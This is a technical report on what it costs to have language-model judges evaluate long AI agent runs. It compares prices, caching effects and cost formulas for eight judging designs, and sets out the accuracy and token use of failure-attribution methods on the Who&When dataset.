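# What it costs to have language models judge long agent runs

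## Agent runs, judges and what is paid for

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, and reading the results. One attempt can take hundreds of these actions. Afterwards someone has to find out whether the attempt worked and, often, where it went wrong. People can do this, but they read slowly and cost a lot, so developers and researchers now give much of the work to a second language model, the judge. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use judges' verdicts to compare models, reward them during training and filter their training data.

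A judge is a language model, like the agent, and its provider charges for all the text it reads and writes. The record of a long run contains a lot of text. Judging can add a few percent to the cost of a run or double it, depending on how long the run is and on how often and in what form the judge reads the record.

### What a run contains

A trajectory, or run, is the full record of one attempt. It contains the instructions, everything the model wrote, its tool calls, and whatever the tools or the screen returned. A step is one model action and the observation it produces.

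Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, trace a short run of 31 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to resolve an issue in astropy, a Python library for astronomy. It worked inside OpenHands, a framework that connects a language model to a computer. In the first step the model only planned. At step 10 it opened a test file and wrote a small script to reproduce the problem, and at step 17 it wrote another script for debugging. It ran tests at step 23 and again at step 28, when it also deleted its temporary files. At step 31 it summarized the fix.

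For most of these steps, the record contains both the model's command or text and the file contents, test output or error message that came back. What came back can be much longer than what the model wrote, since opening a file copies its contents into the record.

### What a judge receives and returns

In the simplest case, the judge gets a fixed input. You et al. write this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing being evaluated, C is the supplied context (grading criteria, reference answers, worked examples) and ŷ is the verdict. With the astropy run as x, the verdict could be a pass or fail on whether the issue is fixed, or a score, perhaps against a rubric, which is a list of separately checkable requirements. It could also be a label for each of the 31 steps, so that a developer can see where the agent first went wrong.

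Whole-trajectory judging uses one call that reads the entire run. Per-step judging makes a separate call for each step, with or without the earlier steps in the input. Because a judge may answer differently on a second try, some evaluators also use repeated judging, which means paying for several independent verdicts on the same run and averaging them or counting votes.

Some judges gather evidence beyond the packet they are given, because a record can lack the decisive fact, such as what a database looked like after the last command. Most of the survey by You and colleagues is about judges that rerun code, open files or search for documents before deciding. Such a judge is itself an agent and has an agent's running costs. In *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, the software engineer Nitish Mane (2026) recommends the opposite approach, in which the reviewing model sees only the finished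 change and its specification. Mane argues that if the expensive reviewing model has to read everything that the cheap working model read, the tokens have only moved from one to the other. This approach works for a verdict on the finished product, but not for labelling each step, because the judge then has to see the steps.

### How a model reads and writes

Models process text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. Anthropic's *Pricing* page says a token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. It estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a large page of documentation 25,000, so a single tool call that fetches a large page can add more tokens than dozens of ordinary steps.

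The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output. A run that exceeds a judge's window cannot fit in one call, so someone has to split or condense it.

Each call has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the input tokens, many of them in parallel. During decoding, it writes the output one token at a time because each new token depends on all those before it, which makes decoding slower per token. Much of the output may be reasoning tokens, which the model generates to think before it states its verdict. Many models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how many of these they generate; for GPT-6 Astra, it ranges from "low" to "max". Google Cloud charges a single output price for "response and reasoning", so a customer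 can pay for thousands of reasoning tokens to get a one-word verdict.

When a model processes a token, it computes intermediate results that it uses again for later tokens. The KV cache stores these results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Prefix caching reuses them across calls. If a new call begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the provider can load the stored results for those tokens and process only the rest. The match has to be exact from the first token, as Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient* explains for judge calls, so the order of the parts in a judge's prompt affects the bill.

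### Three prices

OpenAI describes a bill as the sum of charges for input, cached input and output, each with its own rate. These categories follow from how models process tokens, since fresh input goes through prefill, cached input mostly skips it, and output needs decoding. The table gives the standard list prices of three leading models in December 2026, in dollars per million tokens, from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud.

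| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Cached as share of fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 5% |

Output costs five times as much as fresh input on all three models, and the gap between output and cached input is much larger. On Claude Fable 5.2, forty cents buys 10,000 tokens of output, 50,000 tokens of fresh input or 2 million tokens of cached input. Smaller models are cheaper; GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra in every column. A developer can use different models for the agent and the judge.

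Providers can charge extra for storing text in the cache and for long inputs. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the uncached input rate to cache text for five minutes and 2 times for an hour, and OpenAI charges 1.25 times for thirty minutes. At 1.25 times, one later read from the cache recovers the surcharge, but a judge that reads a run only once doesn't recover it. Google Cloud doubles the input price of the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, from $2 to $4, once a call exceeds 200,000 tokens, whereas Anthropic's recent models cost the same per token at 900,000 as at 9,000.

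The same kind of token may cost a good deal less for a judge than for the agent, because some providers discount requests that can wait. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of such requests, and OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% off with an eight-hour one. A judge of finished runs can usually accept these delays, but they are impractical for an agent, which needs the answer to each call before it can make the next. At up to two hours per step, the 31 steps of the astropy run could take two and a half days.

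### Why a run is mostly a bill for reading

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the framework around it has to resend the instructions, the tool definitions and the whole history at every step, along with the last tool's output. *FlowPlan* (2026), a proposal for cheaper coding agents, starts from the fact that token use grows with both the number of calls and the amount of old context in each call.

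In an idealized run where each of n steps adds s tokens, the agent's second call reads s tokens of history, the third reads 2s, and so on, for a total of s × n(n − 1)/2, not counting the opening instructions. With 31 steps of 2,000 tokens each, the record is 62,000 tokens long, but the agent reads 930,000 tokens of history during the run, fifteen times the length of the record. Doubling the number of steps doubles the length of the record and roughly quadruples the reading.

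In a study presented at COLM 2026, a conference on language models, Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. On average, an agentic coding task used 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a coding puzzle that a model answers in one go. They attribute the gap to "exponential growth" of the input, but in the set-up they describe, the full history is resent unchanged each time, so the growth is quadratic, as in the sum above.

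They then split the cost of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs by phase, from setting up through exploring and fixing to the final clean-up. Cached input was the largest item in every phase, in both tokens and dollars. The cost of re-reading rose gently from step to step, while the cost of a step spiked when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote something long. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reviews several studies of agent runs and likewise concludes that accumulated context, not generated output, accounts for most tokens and most cost. Mane cites figures from the cost-tracking company Vantage that put input at about 85% of the cost of a typical session.

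The part of that finding about dollar costs may be out of date. When Bai and colleagues made their measurements, cached input on Sonnet 4.5 cost a tenth as much as fresh input. It now costs a twentieth or a fortieth as much on the leading models. In September 2026 Anthropic cut by 75% its charge for text that a model has already processed, which should make long-running agents cheaper, according to Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The agent still reads the same number of tokens, but re-reading now makes up a smaller share of its bill, and output and fresh input make up a larger share.

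Token use also varies widely around the average. In the data of Bai and colleagues, the task that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. When one model attempted the same task four times, the largest attempt typically used twice as many tokens as the smallest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Accuracy peaked at intermediate token use, and the high-token runs were full of repeated views and edits of the same files. Models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved, about 2 million more for Kimi-K2. Anyone who judges runs to find out what went wrong should therefore expect long records. The models' forecasts of their own token use, made before starting, had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were systematically too low.

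### Four measures that can disagree

"Cost" can mean tokens, compute, money or waiting time. Tokens are a count of the text that goes in and out. Compute is the arithmetic the chips perform. It is not proportional to tokens, because cached text skips most of its prefill and each token takes more work to process when more text comes before it. Money depends on the provider's price list, which can change at any time. Waiting time depends mostly on how much decoding has to happen in sequence.

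Token use, cost and speed do not always move together. Among the seven agent frameworks in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), OpenHands used the most tokens, but caching kept it from being the most expensive. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* recounts an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and read it again. When Microsoft rearranged its judge prompts so that far more of the input came from the cache, the judges answered only 5 to 16% faster.

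Judging designs can also rank differently by cost than by speed. A judge that spends 10,000 reasoning tokens and one that reads 50,000 fresh tokens both cost forty cents on Claude Fable 5.2, but the first takes much longer. Per-step calls can run in parallel, so a judge that rereads all the earlier steps in each call may finish sooner than a single call that reasons at length about the whole run, even though it reads many times more text.

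The judging-to-run ratio is the cost of judging a run divided by the cost of generating it, so at a ratio of 1, judging doubles the bill. Measuring the ratio in tokens gives a very different result from measuring it in dollars. In the idealized run above, a judge that reads the record once takes in 62,000 tokens, a fifteenth of the history that the agent read. At the prices of Claude Fable 5.2, the judge's reading costs about $0.50 as fresh input, while all of the agent's re-reading costs $0.19 if it comes from the cache. If cached input were priced at a tenth of fresh input, the same re-reading would have cost $0.74. The agent also pays for its output and for the first processing of each new token, so the full ratio is lower than $0.50 to $0.19. Deeper cache discounts raise the ratio because they reduce the agent's costs at every step but don't reduce the cost of a judge that reads the run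 once.

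## One hundred-step run priced under eight judging designs

We can calculate the full ratio of judging cost to run cost for a hypothetical run of n = 100 steps of T = 1,000 tokens each. In every step, the agent writes a = 300 tokens and the tools return the other 700. Output costs p = 5 times as much as fresh input, and cached input costs c = 0.1 times as much as fresh input. The judge is the same model as the agent, and we ignore the cost of fixed prompts such as instructions and tool definitions.

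Costs below are in units of the price of one fresh input token, as in *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of how agents compress their context. GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both have exactly these price ratios. OpenAI charges $10 per million fresh input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so 100,000 units on that model cost one dollar.

The size of the run is realistic. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analysed two public collections of people's sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Sessions averaged 84 steps and 99,000 tokens in one, and 87 steps and 140,000 tokens in the other. Benchmark runs are shorter. When Park and colleagues ran the small model GPT-6 Luna on 100 coding tasks, it took 32 steps per task on average and wrote about 350 tokens per step.

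### What the run itself costs

Park and colleagues price cache writes separately from other input. The imagined run ignores that surcharge, which leaves output, fresh input and cached input.

At step k, the agent's input contains the k − 1 steps before it. All but the latest were already in the previous call, so the agent pays the cached rate for k − 2 steps and the full rate for one. The full rate also applies to the 300 tokens that the agent wrote itself, because they now come back as input for the first time. Over n steps this adds up to:

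run = p·a·n + T(n − 1) + c·T(n − 1)(n − 2)/2

Output costs 150,000 units, fresh input 99,000 and cached input 485,100. The total is 734,100 units, or $7.34 on GPT-6 Astra. Re-reading cached input makes up two thirds of the bill. In Park and colleagues' real sessions and test runs, the share spent on re-reading rose with context length and reached 73%.

Without caching, the same run would cost 5.1 million units, seven times as much. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which measured several agent applications, calls prefix caching a necessity for this kind of work. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested four flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 500 agent sessions and found that caching significantly lowered the cost on all four.

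### Eight ways to judge it

In the table, v is the length of a verdict in tokens (2,000 for a verdict on the whole run and 200 for a verdict on one step), and r is the number of reasoning tokens per call.

| Judging design | Formula | Cost | Share of run cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole run | nT + pv | 110,000 | 15% |
| Five such calls, cached | nT + 4cnT + 5pv | 190,000 | 26% |
| One call with r = 20,000 | nT + p(v + r) | 210,000 | 29% |
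| Five calls, uncached | 5(nT + pv) | 550,000 | 75% |
| A call per step on the last five steps, uncached | T(5n − 10) + pvn | 590,000 | 80% |
| A call per step on the full history, cached | nT + cTn(n − 1)/2 + pvn | 695,000 | 95% |
| The same with r = 2,000 in each call | nT + cTn(n − 1)/2 + p(v + r)n | 1,695,000 | 2.3 times |
| A call per step on the full history, uncached | Tn(n + 1)/2 + pvn | 5,150,000 | 7.0 times |

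A single call is cheap because it reads each step once, whereas the agent reads an average step about 50 times. The judge's input costs ten times as much per token as the agent's re-reading, which offsets much of this saving but not all. To cost as much as the run, a single call would have to write about 127,000 tokens, just under GPT-6 Astra's limit of 128,000 per response.

The single call could in principle be even cheaper if the judge is the same model as the agent and its prompt starts with exactly the tokens of the agent's last call. Most of the record would then already be in the cache, and the call would cost about 21,000 units, 3% of the cost of the run. The agent's own instructions must stay at the top, the grading instructions must come after the record, and the call must go out before the cache expires. However, the judge would then read the run as a continuation of its own conversation,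 which may make its verdict less impartial.

Getting five verdicts on the same run means sending the same input five times. With caching, each verdict after the first costs 20,000 units, half for re-reading the record and half for writing the verdict. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* page, a cache entry becomes available only once the first response has begun, so five calls sent at the same moment are all billed at the full rate. To pay 26% instead of 75%, an evaluator has to send one call, wait for its response to start, and then send the other four.

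A judge that reads the full history at every step does almost the same reading as the agent. It reads one more step at the end but writes 200 tokens per step where the agent writes 300, so its bill is slightly lower when both have caching. If neither had caching, the judge would cost 5.15 million units and the run 5.1 million, again a ratio of about 1. The factor of seven appears only when the agent gets the cache discount and the judge doesn't. This can easily happen by accident, for instance if the judge's prompt opens with the number of the step under review, which changes from call to call. Sending all 100 calls at once has the same effect, so a developer may have to choose between speed and a low price when judging every step.

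Limiting the judge to the last five steps saves little compared with caching the full history. The window moves forward by one step per call, so every call begins with different tokens and can't use the cache. The judge reads nearly every step five times at the full rate. With the full history and caching, it reads each step once at the full rate and then about 50 times on average at a tenth of that rate, which costs as much as six full-rate readings. For runs of up to 78 steps, reading the full history with caching is cheaper than reading the last five steps.

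In one method from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the judge goes step by step and stops at the first mistake it finds. On the imagined run, a cached full-history judge that stopped at step 50 would cost 222,500 units, about a third of the cost of judging all 100 steps.

Explicit reasoning costs the same per token in every design, but designs differ in how many calls include it. In a single call, 20,000 reasoning tokens cost as much as reading the entire record. Judging each step separately, with only 2,000 reasoning tokens per call, uses 200,000 reasoning tokens over 100 calls. Those tokens alone cost 1 million units, more than the run itself.

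### Cheaper cached input makes judging relatively dearer

The rate for cached input is the assumption that matters most in this example, and 0.1 is already out of date for the strongest models. The run costs 734,100 units at that rate, 491,550 at 0.05 (the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5), and 370,275 at 0.025 (the rate for Claude Fable 5.2).

| Judging cost as share of run cost | Cached at 0.1 | At 0.05 | At 0.025 |
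|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 15% | 22% | 30% |
| Five calls, cached | 26% | 35% | 43% |
| One call, 20,000 reasoning tokens | 29% | 43% | 57% |
| Five calls, uncached | 75% | 112% | 149% |
| Per step, last five steps, uncached | 80% | 120% | 159% |
| Per step, full history, cached | 95% | 91% | 87% |
| The same with 2,000 reasoning tokens per call | 2.3 times | 2.9 times | 3.6 times |
| Per step, full history, uncached | 7.0 times | 10.5 times | 13.9 times |

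Five uncached verdicts and per-step judging with a five-step window both cost less than the run at the old rate but more than the run at the new ones. Only the cached full-history judge without reasoning becomes cheaper relative to the run, because most of its bill is for the same re-reading that the agent does. At the 0.025 rate, it costs little more than half as much as the five-step window and gives the judge far more information.

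### Longer runs

With the cached rate back at 0.1, a run of n steps costs 50n² + 2,350n − 900 units and a single judge call costs 1,000n + 10,000. When n is large, the squared term is nearly the whole cost of the run, so the judge call's cost as a share of the run's approaches T·n divided by c·T·n²/2, or 2/(c·n). With c = 0.1, that is 20/n. This approximation gives 20% at 100 steps and 2.0% at 1,000 steps. The true figures are 15% and 1.9%, lower because the approximation leaves out the cost of the agent's output and fresh input.

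The cached full-history judge costs 50n² + 1,950n. This has the same squared term as the agent's cost, so the ratio of the two costs approaches 1 as n grows.

| Judging cost as share of run cost | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 72% | 15% | 1.9% |
| Per step, last five steps, uncached | 1.8 times | 80% | 11% |
| Per step, full history, cached | 89% | 95% | 99% |
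| The same with 2,000 reasoning tokens per call | 4.5 times | 2.3 times | 1.2 times |
| Per step, full history, uncached | 2.4 times | 7.0 times | 9.6 times |

The cost of reasoning grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the cost of re-reading grows with the square of that number. In very long runs, re-reading therefore dominates, and even a judge that reasons at every step costs about as much as the run itself. The uncached judge's cost approaches 1/c times that of the run, where c is the cached price as a fraction of the normal input price. That multiple is 10 here and would be 40 at the cached rate of Claude Fable 5.2.

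A ten-step run, by contrast, costs only 27,600 units, so a 2,000-token verdict adds 36%. An evaluator with thousands of short runs will save more by asking for shorter verdicts than by trimming the record.

These shares depend more on the number of steps than on the length of the record. Park and colleagues found that among sessions with similar token counts, those with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much, because every call re-reads the context. A judge that reads the finished record once doesn't incur that cost. If the 100,000 tokens had accumulated in 20 steps of 5,000 tokens each, with the agent still writing 30% of the tokens, the run would cost 330,500 units and a single judge call would add 33%. If the same 100,000 tokens had accumulated in 500 steps, the run would cost 2.7 million units and the same call would add 4%.

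### A cheaper or dearer judge

If the judge and the agent are different models with the same ratios between their three prices, every share above is multiplied by the judge's price divided by the agent's. If GPT-6.2 Astra runs the task and GPT-6.2 Sol judges it at a quarter of the price, a single call adds about 6% to the bill and the cached full-history judge adds 23%. Without caching, the full-history judge costs 2.6 times as much as the run, even at Sol's lower price. If the roles are reversed and a strong judge checks a cheap agent, a single call adds 90% and the cached per-step judge costs 3.6 times as much as the run.

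A batch discount works like a cheaper judge: Anthropic's halves the judge's share, and it combines with the discount for cached input.

Some judge models cost more per token when the record is long. Anthropic charges $0.10 per million input tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5, but $0.50 per million if the prompt is over 100,000 tokens, and the output price also rises fivefold. The imagined record is exactly 100,000 tokens long, so adding a single sentence of grading instructions would put the prompt over the limit and raise the cost of the verdict from 1.1 cents to 5.5 cents. Both amounts are small compared with the $1.97 cost of a run on Claude Opus 5.5.

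### An agent that summarises its own history

Long runs rarely keep their whole history in context to the end. When the context gets too large, the framework can have a model summarise it and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. Suppose this happens every 50 steps and leaves a 2,000-token summary. The summarising call reads the whole context. *Beyond Token Savings* charges that reading at the full rate, and this estimate does the same. The agent also reads the summary at the full rate the first time, because compaction can prevent reuse of the cache from the first changed token onward, as OpenAI warns.

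The first 50 steps then cost 241,600 units, the summary 60,000 and the last 50 steps 253,400, for a total of 555,000, a saving of 24%. Park and colleagues calculate the net gain from compression by multiplying the tokens removed by the remaining steps and the cached rate, then subtracting the cost of producing and storing the summary and of any extra steps the agent takes because it lost information. With no extra steps, this gives 240,000 − 62,000 = 178,000, almost the same as the saving from the full calculation.

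From then on, every 50 steps cost 315,400 units including the summary, or about 6,300 per step, so the cost of the run grows linearly with n. Without summaries, the thousandth step alone would cost about 102,000 units.

This changes the comparison for long runs. A single judge call that reads the full record adds 20% to the cost of the run at 100 steps and 16% at 1,000, and its share hardly falls after that because the judge's cost and the agent's now grow at the same rate. The cached full-history judge costs 1.25 times as much as the run at 100 steps and 8.3 times as much at 1,000. That ratio no longer has a ceiling, because the judge's reading still grows with the square of n while the agent's does not. With the five-step window, the judge costs about as much as the run at any length.

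A per-step judge can avoid the growth by reading only the agent's context at that step, which is the latest summary and the steps since. Its cost then settles at about 74% of the run's, because it writes shorter outputs than the agent and doesn't produce the summaries. However, it will miss any earlier mistake that the summary left out.

The record may also become too long for one call. After 1,000 steps it contains a million tokens, more than GPT-6 Astra accepts as input, although the agent never had more than 52,000 in its context. A record of 900 steps would fit, but OpenAI charges twice the input rate and 1.5 times the output rate for the whole request when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. Judging the record in one call would cost $18.15. Splitting it into four equal parts, with one call for each, would cost $9.40 in total, but no call would then include both a mistake in the first quarter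 and its consequences in the third. On Anthropic's larger models, which have no surcharge for long inputs, splitting saves nothing.

### How much the other assumptions matter

Apart from those about the cached rate and whether the agent summarises, most of the simplifications change the results by a few percentage points.

Fixed prompts make the run more expensive. Park and colleagues counted 12,800 tokens of system prompt and tool definitions in Claude Code, which the agent sends with every call. Including them would add 19% to the cost of the imagined run and lower the cost of a single judging call from 15% to about 13% of the run's cost. The judge also has fixed prompts, and Microsoft describes instructions, criteria and examples of a few thousand tokens. At 3,000 tokens, these add little to the cost of one call, but sending them 100 times without caching, as a per-step judge would, costs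 300,000 units, or 41% of the cost of the run.

Real steps also differ in size, and the large ones tend to come early. In the runs that Bai and colleagues split into phases, setting up and exploring took up the first 40% of the rounds, and a coding agent reads much of the code while exploring. It re-reads all of that early material at every later step. One run that Park and colleagues show in detail reached a context of 61,300 tokens after 92 calls. Its prompts totalled 4.0 million tokens, compared with about 3 million if the steps had been equal. The formula is therefore more likely to underestimate the run's cost than to overestimate it, and so more likely to overstate the judge's share.

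The agent's output has less influence. A single judge call would add 17% to the run's cost if the agent wrote 100 of every 1,000 tokens instead of 300, and 12% if it wrote 600. Reasoning tokens that never enter the record would matter more. At 1,000 per step, they would add 500,000 units to the run, and the single call would then add only 9%. Charging cache writes at 1.25 times the fresh rate changes the shares of the single call and the cached per-step judge by less than one percentage point.

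An expired cache can cost more than that surcharge. Anthropic's cheaper cache lasts five minutes, and a test suite can easily take longer. If the cache expires before step 80, the agent has to read 78 old steps again at the full rate. That one expiry adds about 70,000 units, nearly a tenth of the run's cost.

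## Who&When: reading a log at once, step by step or by halves

Comparing the costs of judging designs doesn't show whether the more expensive ones give better verdicts. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues measured both token use and accuracy on a single task, in which the judge reads the log of a failed run and names the step that made it fail.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents take turns on one problem. The problems came from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks of real-world questions for general assistants. For 126 of the failures, an algorithm assembled a team of agents to suit the question, and the logs have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team whose agents browse the web and read files, among other things, and these logs have 5 to 130 steps. Each log is labeled with the agent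 responsible for the failure and the step at which that agent went wrong, which is where the dataset gets its name.

The second label marks the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, if the later steps had followed from the corrected action. Three experts decided this by reading the logs, without rerunning anything. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the work, which is 84 hours in total or about 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels and discussed those until they agreed, so a judge can disagree with the label on a hard log without being plainly wrong.

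### Three procedures and their token formulas

Zhang and colleagues had a language model look for the mistake in three ways. In the first, the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the second, the step-by-step method, it reads the log up to each step in turn and stops at the first error it reports. In the third, a binary search, it reads the whole log and reports only whether the mistake is in the first or second half. It then repeats this on the half it chose until one step is left.

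The formulas count only input tokens, because the answers are short. C is the length of the question and instructions, n is the number of steps, T is the average length of a step, and k is the step at which the step-by-step judge stops.

| Procedure | Input tokens |
|---|---|
| All at once | C + nT |
| Step by step | kC + T·k(k + 1)/2 |
| Binary search | ⌈log₂ n⌉·C + nT(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) |

With a log of 64 steps, the binary search reads 64 steps, then 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2, for a total of 126, just under twice 64. Apart from the repeated instructions, the total is close to two full readings for a log of any length and never exceeds them. This is consistent with the measurements on the Magentic-One logs, where the binary search used 34,659 tokens on average and the single reading 17,106, a ratio of 2.03.

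The measured cost also shows that the judge received the whole current range at each step of the binary search, as in the paper's published prompts. In the paper's pseudocode, the judge receives only the first half of the range and answers whether the error is in it, which would come to about one full reading of the log in total. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), a later comparison, gives the same figure for the binary search but 21,581 tokens for the single reading, which would lower the ratio to 1.6.

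In step-by-step reading, a judge that never finds an error uses, by the formula, as many tokens as (n + 1)/2 full readings, or 25.5 for a log of 50 steps. The measured average was 87,720 tokens, only 5.1 times the single reading, because the judge usually stopped early. In a 50-step log, a judge that stops at step 22 has used the equivalent of about five full readings.

Some of this saving comes from the judge's mistakes. The formula assumes the search stops at the true decisive error, but the program stops wherever the judge first reports one. A false alarm at step 5 ends the search early with the wrong answer, so a judge that raised no false alarms would have cost more.

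On the short logs, the three methods use similar numbers of tokens. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* reports 5,833 tokens for reading the whole log at once, 6,533 for reading it step by step and 5,226 for binary search.

With today's caching, judging step by step can cost less than binary search, even though it uses more tokens. The step-by-step prompts put the log before the question, so each call can reuse nearly all of the previous one from the cache. At the price ratios of the imagined run, if the judge stops at step 22 of a 50-step log, the input costs as much as 45 uncached steps. If the judge also writes 100 tokens of explanation per step, the total is about 1.5 times the cost of a single reading. Binary search still costs about 1.9 times as much as a single reading because its prompts name the range under review before the log, so the cache can't reuse the log.

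### What the extra tokens bought in 2025

The main experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In half of the trials, the judge had the correct answer to the question the agents had been working on. The table averages the results with and without that answer for the Magentic-One logs. The last column divides tokens by step accuracy.

| Procedure | Tokens per log | Right agent | Right step | Tokens per correctly named step |
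|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17,106 | 57.0% | 4.4% | 390,000 |
| Binary search | 34,659 | 44.0% | 6.9% | 500,000 |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 36.0% | 7.9% | 1,110,000 |
| Hybrid | 149,177 | 57.0% | 12.3% | 1,210,000 |

The hybrid method first has the judge read the whole log at once to name an agent, then check only that agent's actions step by step. It uses 42% more tokens than the all-at-once and step-by-step methods combined, even though it checks fewer steps. This is probably because skipping the other agents' steps avoids many false alarms that would have ended the search early, so the judge gets further into the log, where each call is longer.

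All of these step accuracies are poor. Random guessing would name the right step in 4.2% of these logs, about as often as the single reading did. The hybrid's 12.3% is seven logs out of 58, so small differences between procedures mean little. The single reading came within five steps of the label in 43% of the logs, compared with 36% for the binary search and 34% for step-by-step reading. The single reading, which was also the cheapest procedure, would therefore have worked best for a developer who only needs to know which part of the log to open.

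Accuracy also fell as logs got longer. Zhang and colleagues sorted the Magentic-One logs into five groups by length, from 5–17 steps to 93–130. Step-by-step reading lost the most accuracy between the shortest group and the longest, where all three procedures scored close to zero. Rereading therefore helped least on the longest logs, which are also the most expensive to reread.

Two reasoning models gave mixed results. With step-by-step reading, OpenAI's o1 named the right step in 13.8% of the long logs, more than the GPT-4o hybrid. With the single reading it reached 10.3%, but its accuracy in naming the agent dropped to 41%. DeepSeek R1 did worse than GPT-4o on three of the four measures. Asking GPT-4o to give a reason with its answer, a cheaper form of reasoning, helped. When Zhang and colleagues removed that request, step-by-step reading became 4.4 percentage points less accurate at naming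 the right step in the short logs.

### Current models on the same logs

These results come from models that were current in early 2025, and newer models do much better. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran the three procedures on all 184 logs with three recent Chinese models. The GPT-4o column below averages the 2025 results for short and long logs, weighted by the number of logs in each group.

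| Right step | GPT-4o | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 10% | 17.9% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Step by step | 16% | 27.2% | 22.3% | 23.4% |
| Binary search | 16% | 31.5% | 34.8% | 37.5% |
| DeFA | – | 52.7% | 48.9% | 50.0% |

The binary search now beats step-by-step reading with all three models, and on the 2025 token counts it uses 40% as many tokens on long logs. On 102 runs of coding agents, however, *TrajAudit* (2026) measured 11.8% step accuracy for the binary search at 169,000 tokens per case and 22.6% for step-by-step reading at 306,000. The binary search also gives a developer no explanation, since it outputs only which half it chose.

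DeFA, the method Deng and colleagues propose, first works out which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces their effects through the run, and chooses among the candidates. If the log is short enough to process in one piece, each of these four operations reads all of it, after a preparatory pass. The total input is therefore at least four times the length of the log, close to what step-by-step reading used with GPT-4o. DeFA's accuracy is about twice what step-by-step reading reaches today.

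More reading doesn't always improve accuracy. Deng and colleagues also tested 300 text logs from Who&When Pro, a successor dataset with deliberately inserted errors. The single reading found the right step in 68 to 72% of these logs, and neither of the other two procedures did better with any of the three models. DeFA still beat the single reading by 6 to 11 points. Inserted errors are probably easier to recognise than the ones agents make on their own.

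The strongest results from plain prompting on long logs come from commercial models. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, apparently with step-by-step reading. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the right step in 39% of the Magentic-One logs, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 36%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29%. Terra did best on the short logs, with 52%. The percentages fit a test set of 28 long logs and 63 short ones, half of the dataset, so Opus 4.8 would have beaten Opus 5 by a single log. All five models are older than the ones priced earlier in this report.

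The same caution applies to new methods that compete for the top score. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the best step accuracy so far, but its gain of 3.45 points on the Magentic-One logs amounts to two logs out of 58.

Another group of methods reruns the failed task instead of only reading its log. One of these, FAMAS, compares many runs to see which actions are associated with failure. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* estimates that FAMAS uses 431,620 tokens per long log. This is exactly twenty times the figure for a single reading, and the ratio is the same for short logs. The estimate therefore seems to count each rerun at the length of its log and leave out the tokens the agents use when they reread their own context. Actual token use would then be higher. Any method that reruns the whole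 task even once has a judging-to-run ratio of about 1 before the judge has read anything.

### Scores instead of text

A decision model takes a context and a question and returns a choice or a probability, without generating text as the judges so far do. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) compared the cost of one such model, TypeSafe AI's Jev 1.13, with that of Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge. The comparison used samples of 180 items from Who&When and 300 from each of three benchmarks of errors in written reasoning. Sonnet 5 named the earliest wrong step in one request per item, while Jev scored every step.

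| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Jev 1.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 1,000 items | $10.7–27.2 | $0.06–0.73 |
| Median waiting time | 7.3–10.3 s | 0.25–0.32 s |

The ranges cover the four benchmarks. On each, Sonnet 5 cost tens to hundreds of times as much as Jev, even though Jev returned a number for every step and Sonnet 5 returned only one answer per item.

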